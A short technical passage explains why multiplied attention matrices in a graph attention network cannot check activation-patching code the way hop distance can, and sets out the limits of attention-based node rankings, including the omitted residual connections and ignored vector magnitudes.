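An attention graph can't be used to check the patching code the way hop distance can. Standard attention gives every node it covers a positive weight, so the graph has no pairs of nodes for which the effect must be exactly zero. The graph is also only an approximation. El and colleagues note that the multiplication ignores nonlinear steps between layers and that averaging the heads may hide differences between them. They tested networks with at most two layers and two heads.

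Multiplying the attention matrices also leaves out the residual connection, which carries each node's state forward. A target that attends to the edited node in layer 1 can keep that information through layer 2 without attending to itself. Adding the identity matrix to each attention matrix before multiplying would include this route, at least roughly.

Attention weights also don't measure the size of the vector a node sends. If the edit doesn't change the vector that the target receives from a node, that node passes on none of the edit's effect, however high its attention weight. The ranking is therefore best used to shortlist nodes, which the researcher then has to edit and patch.
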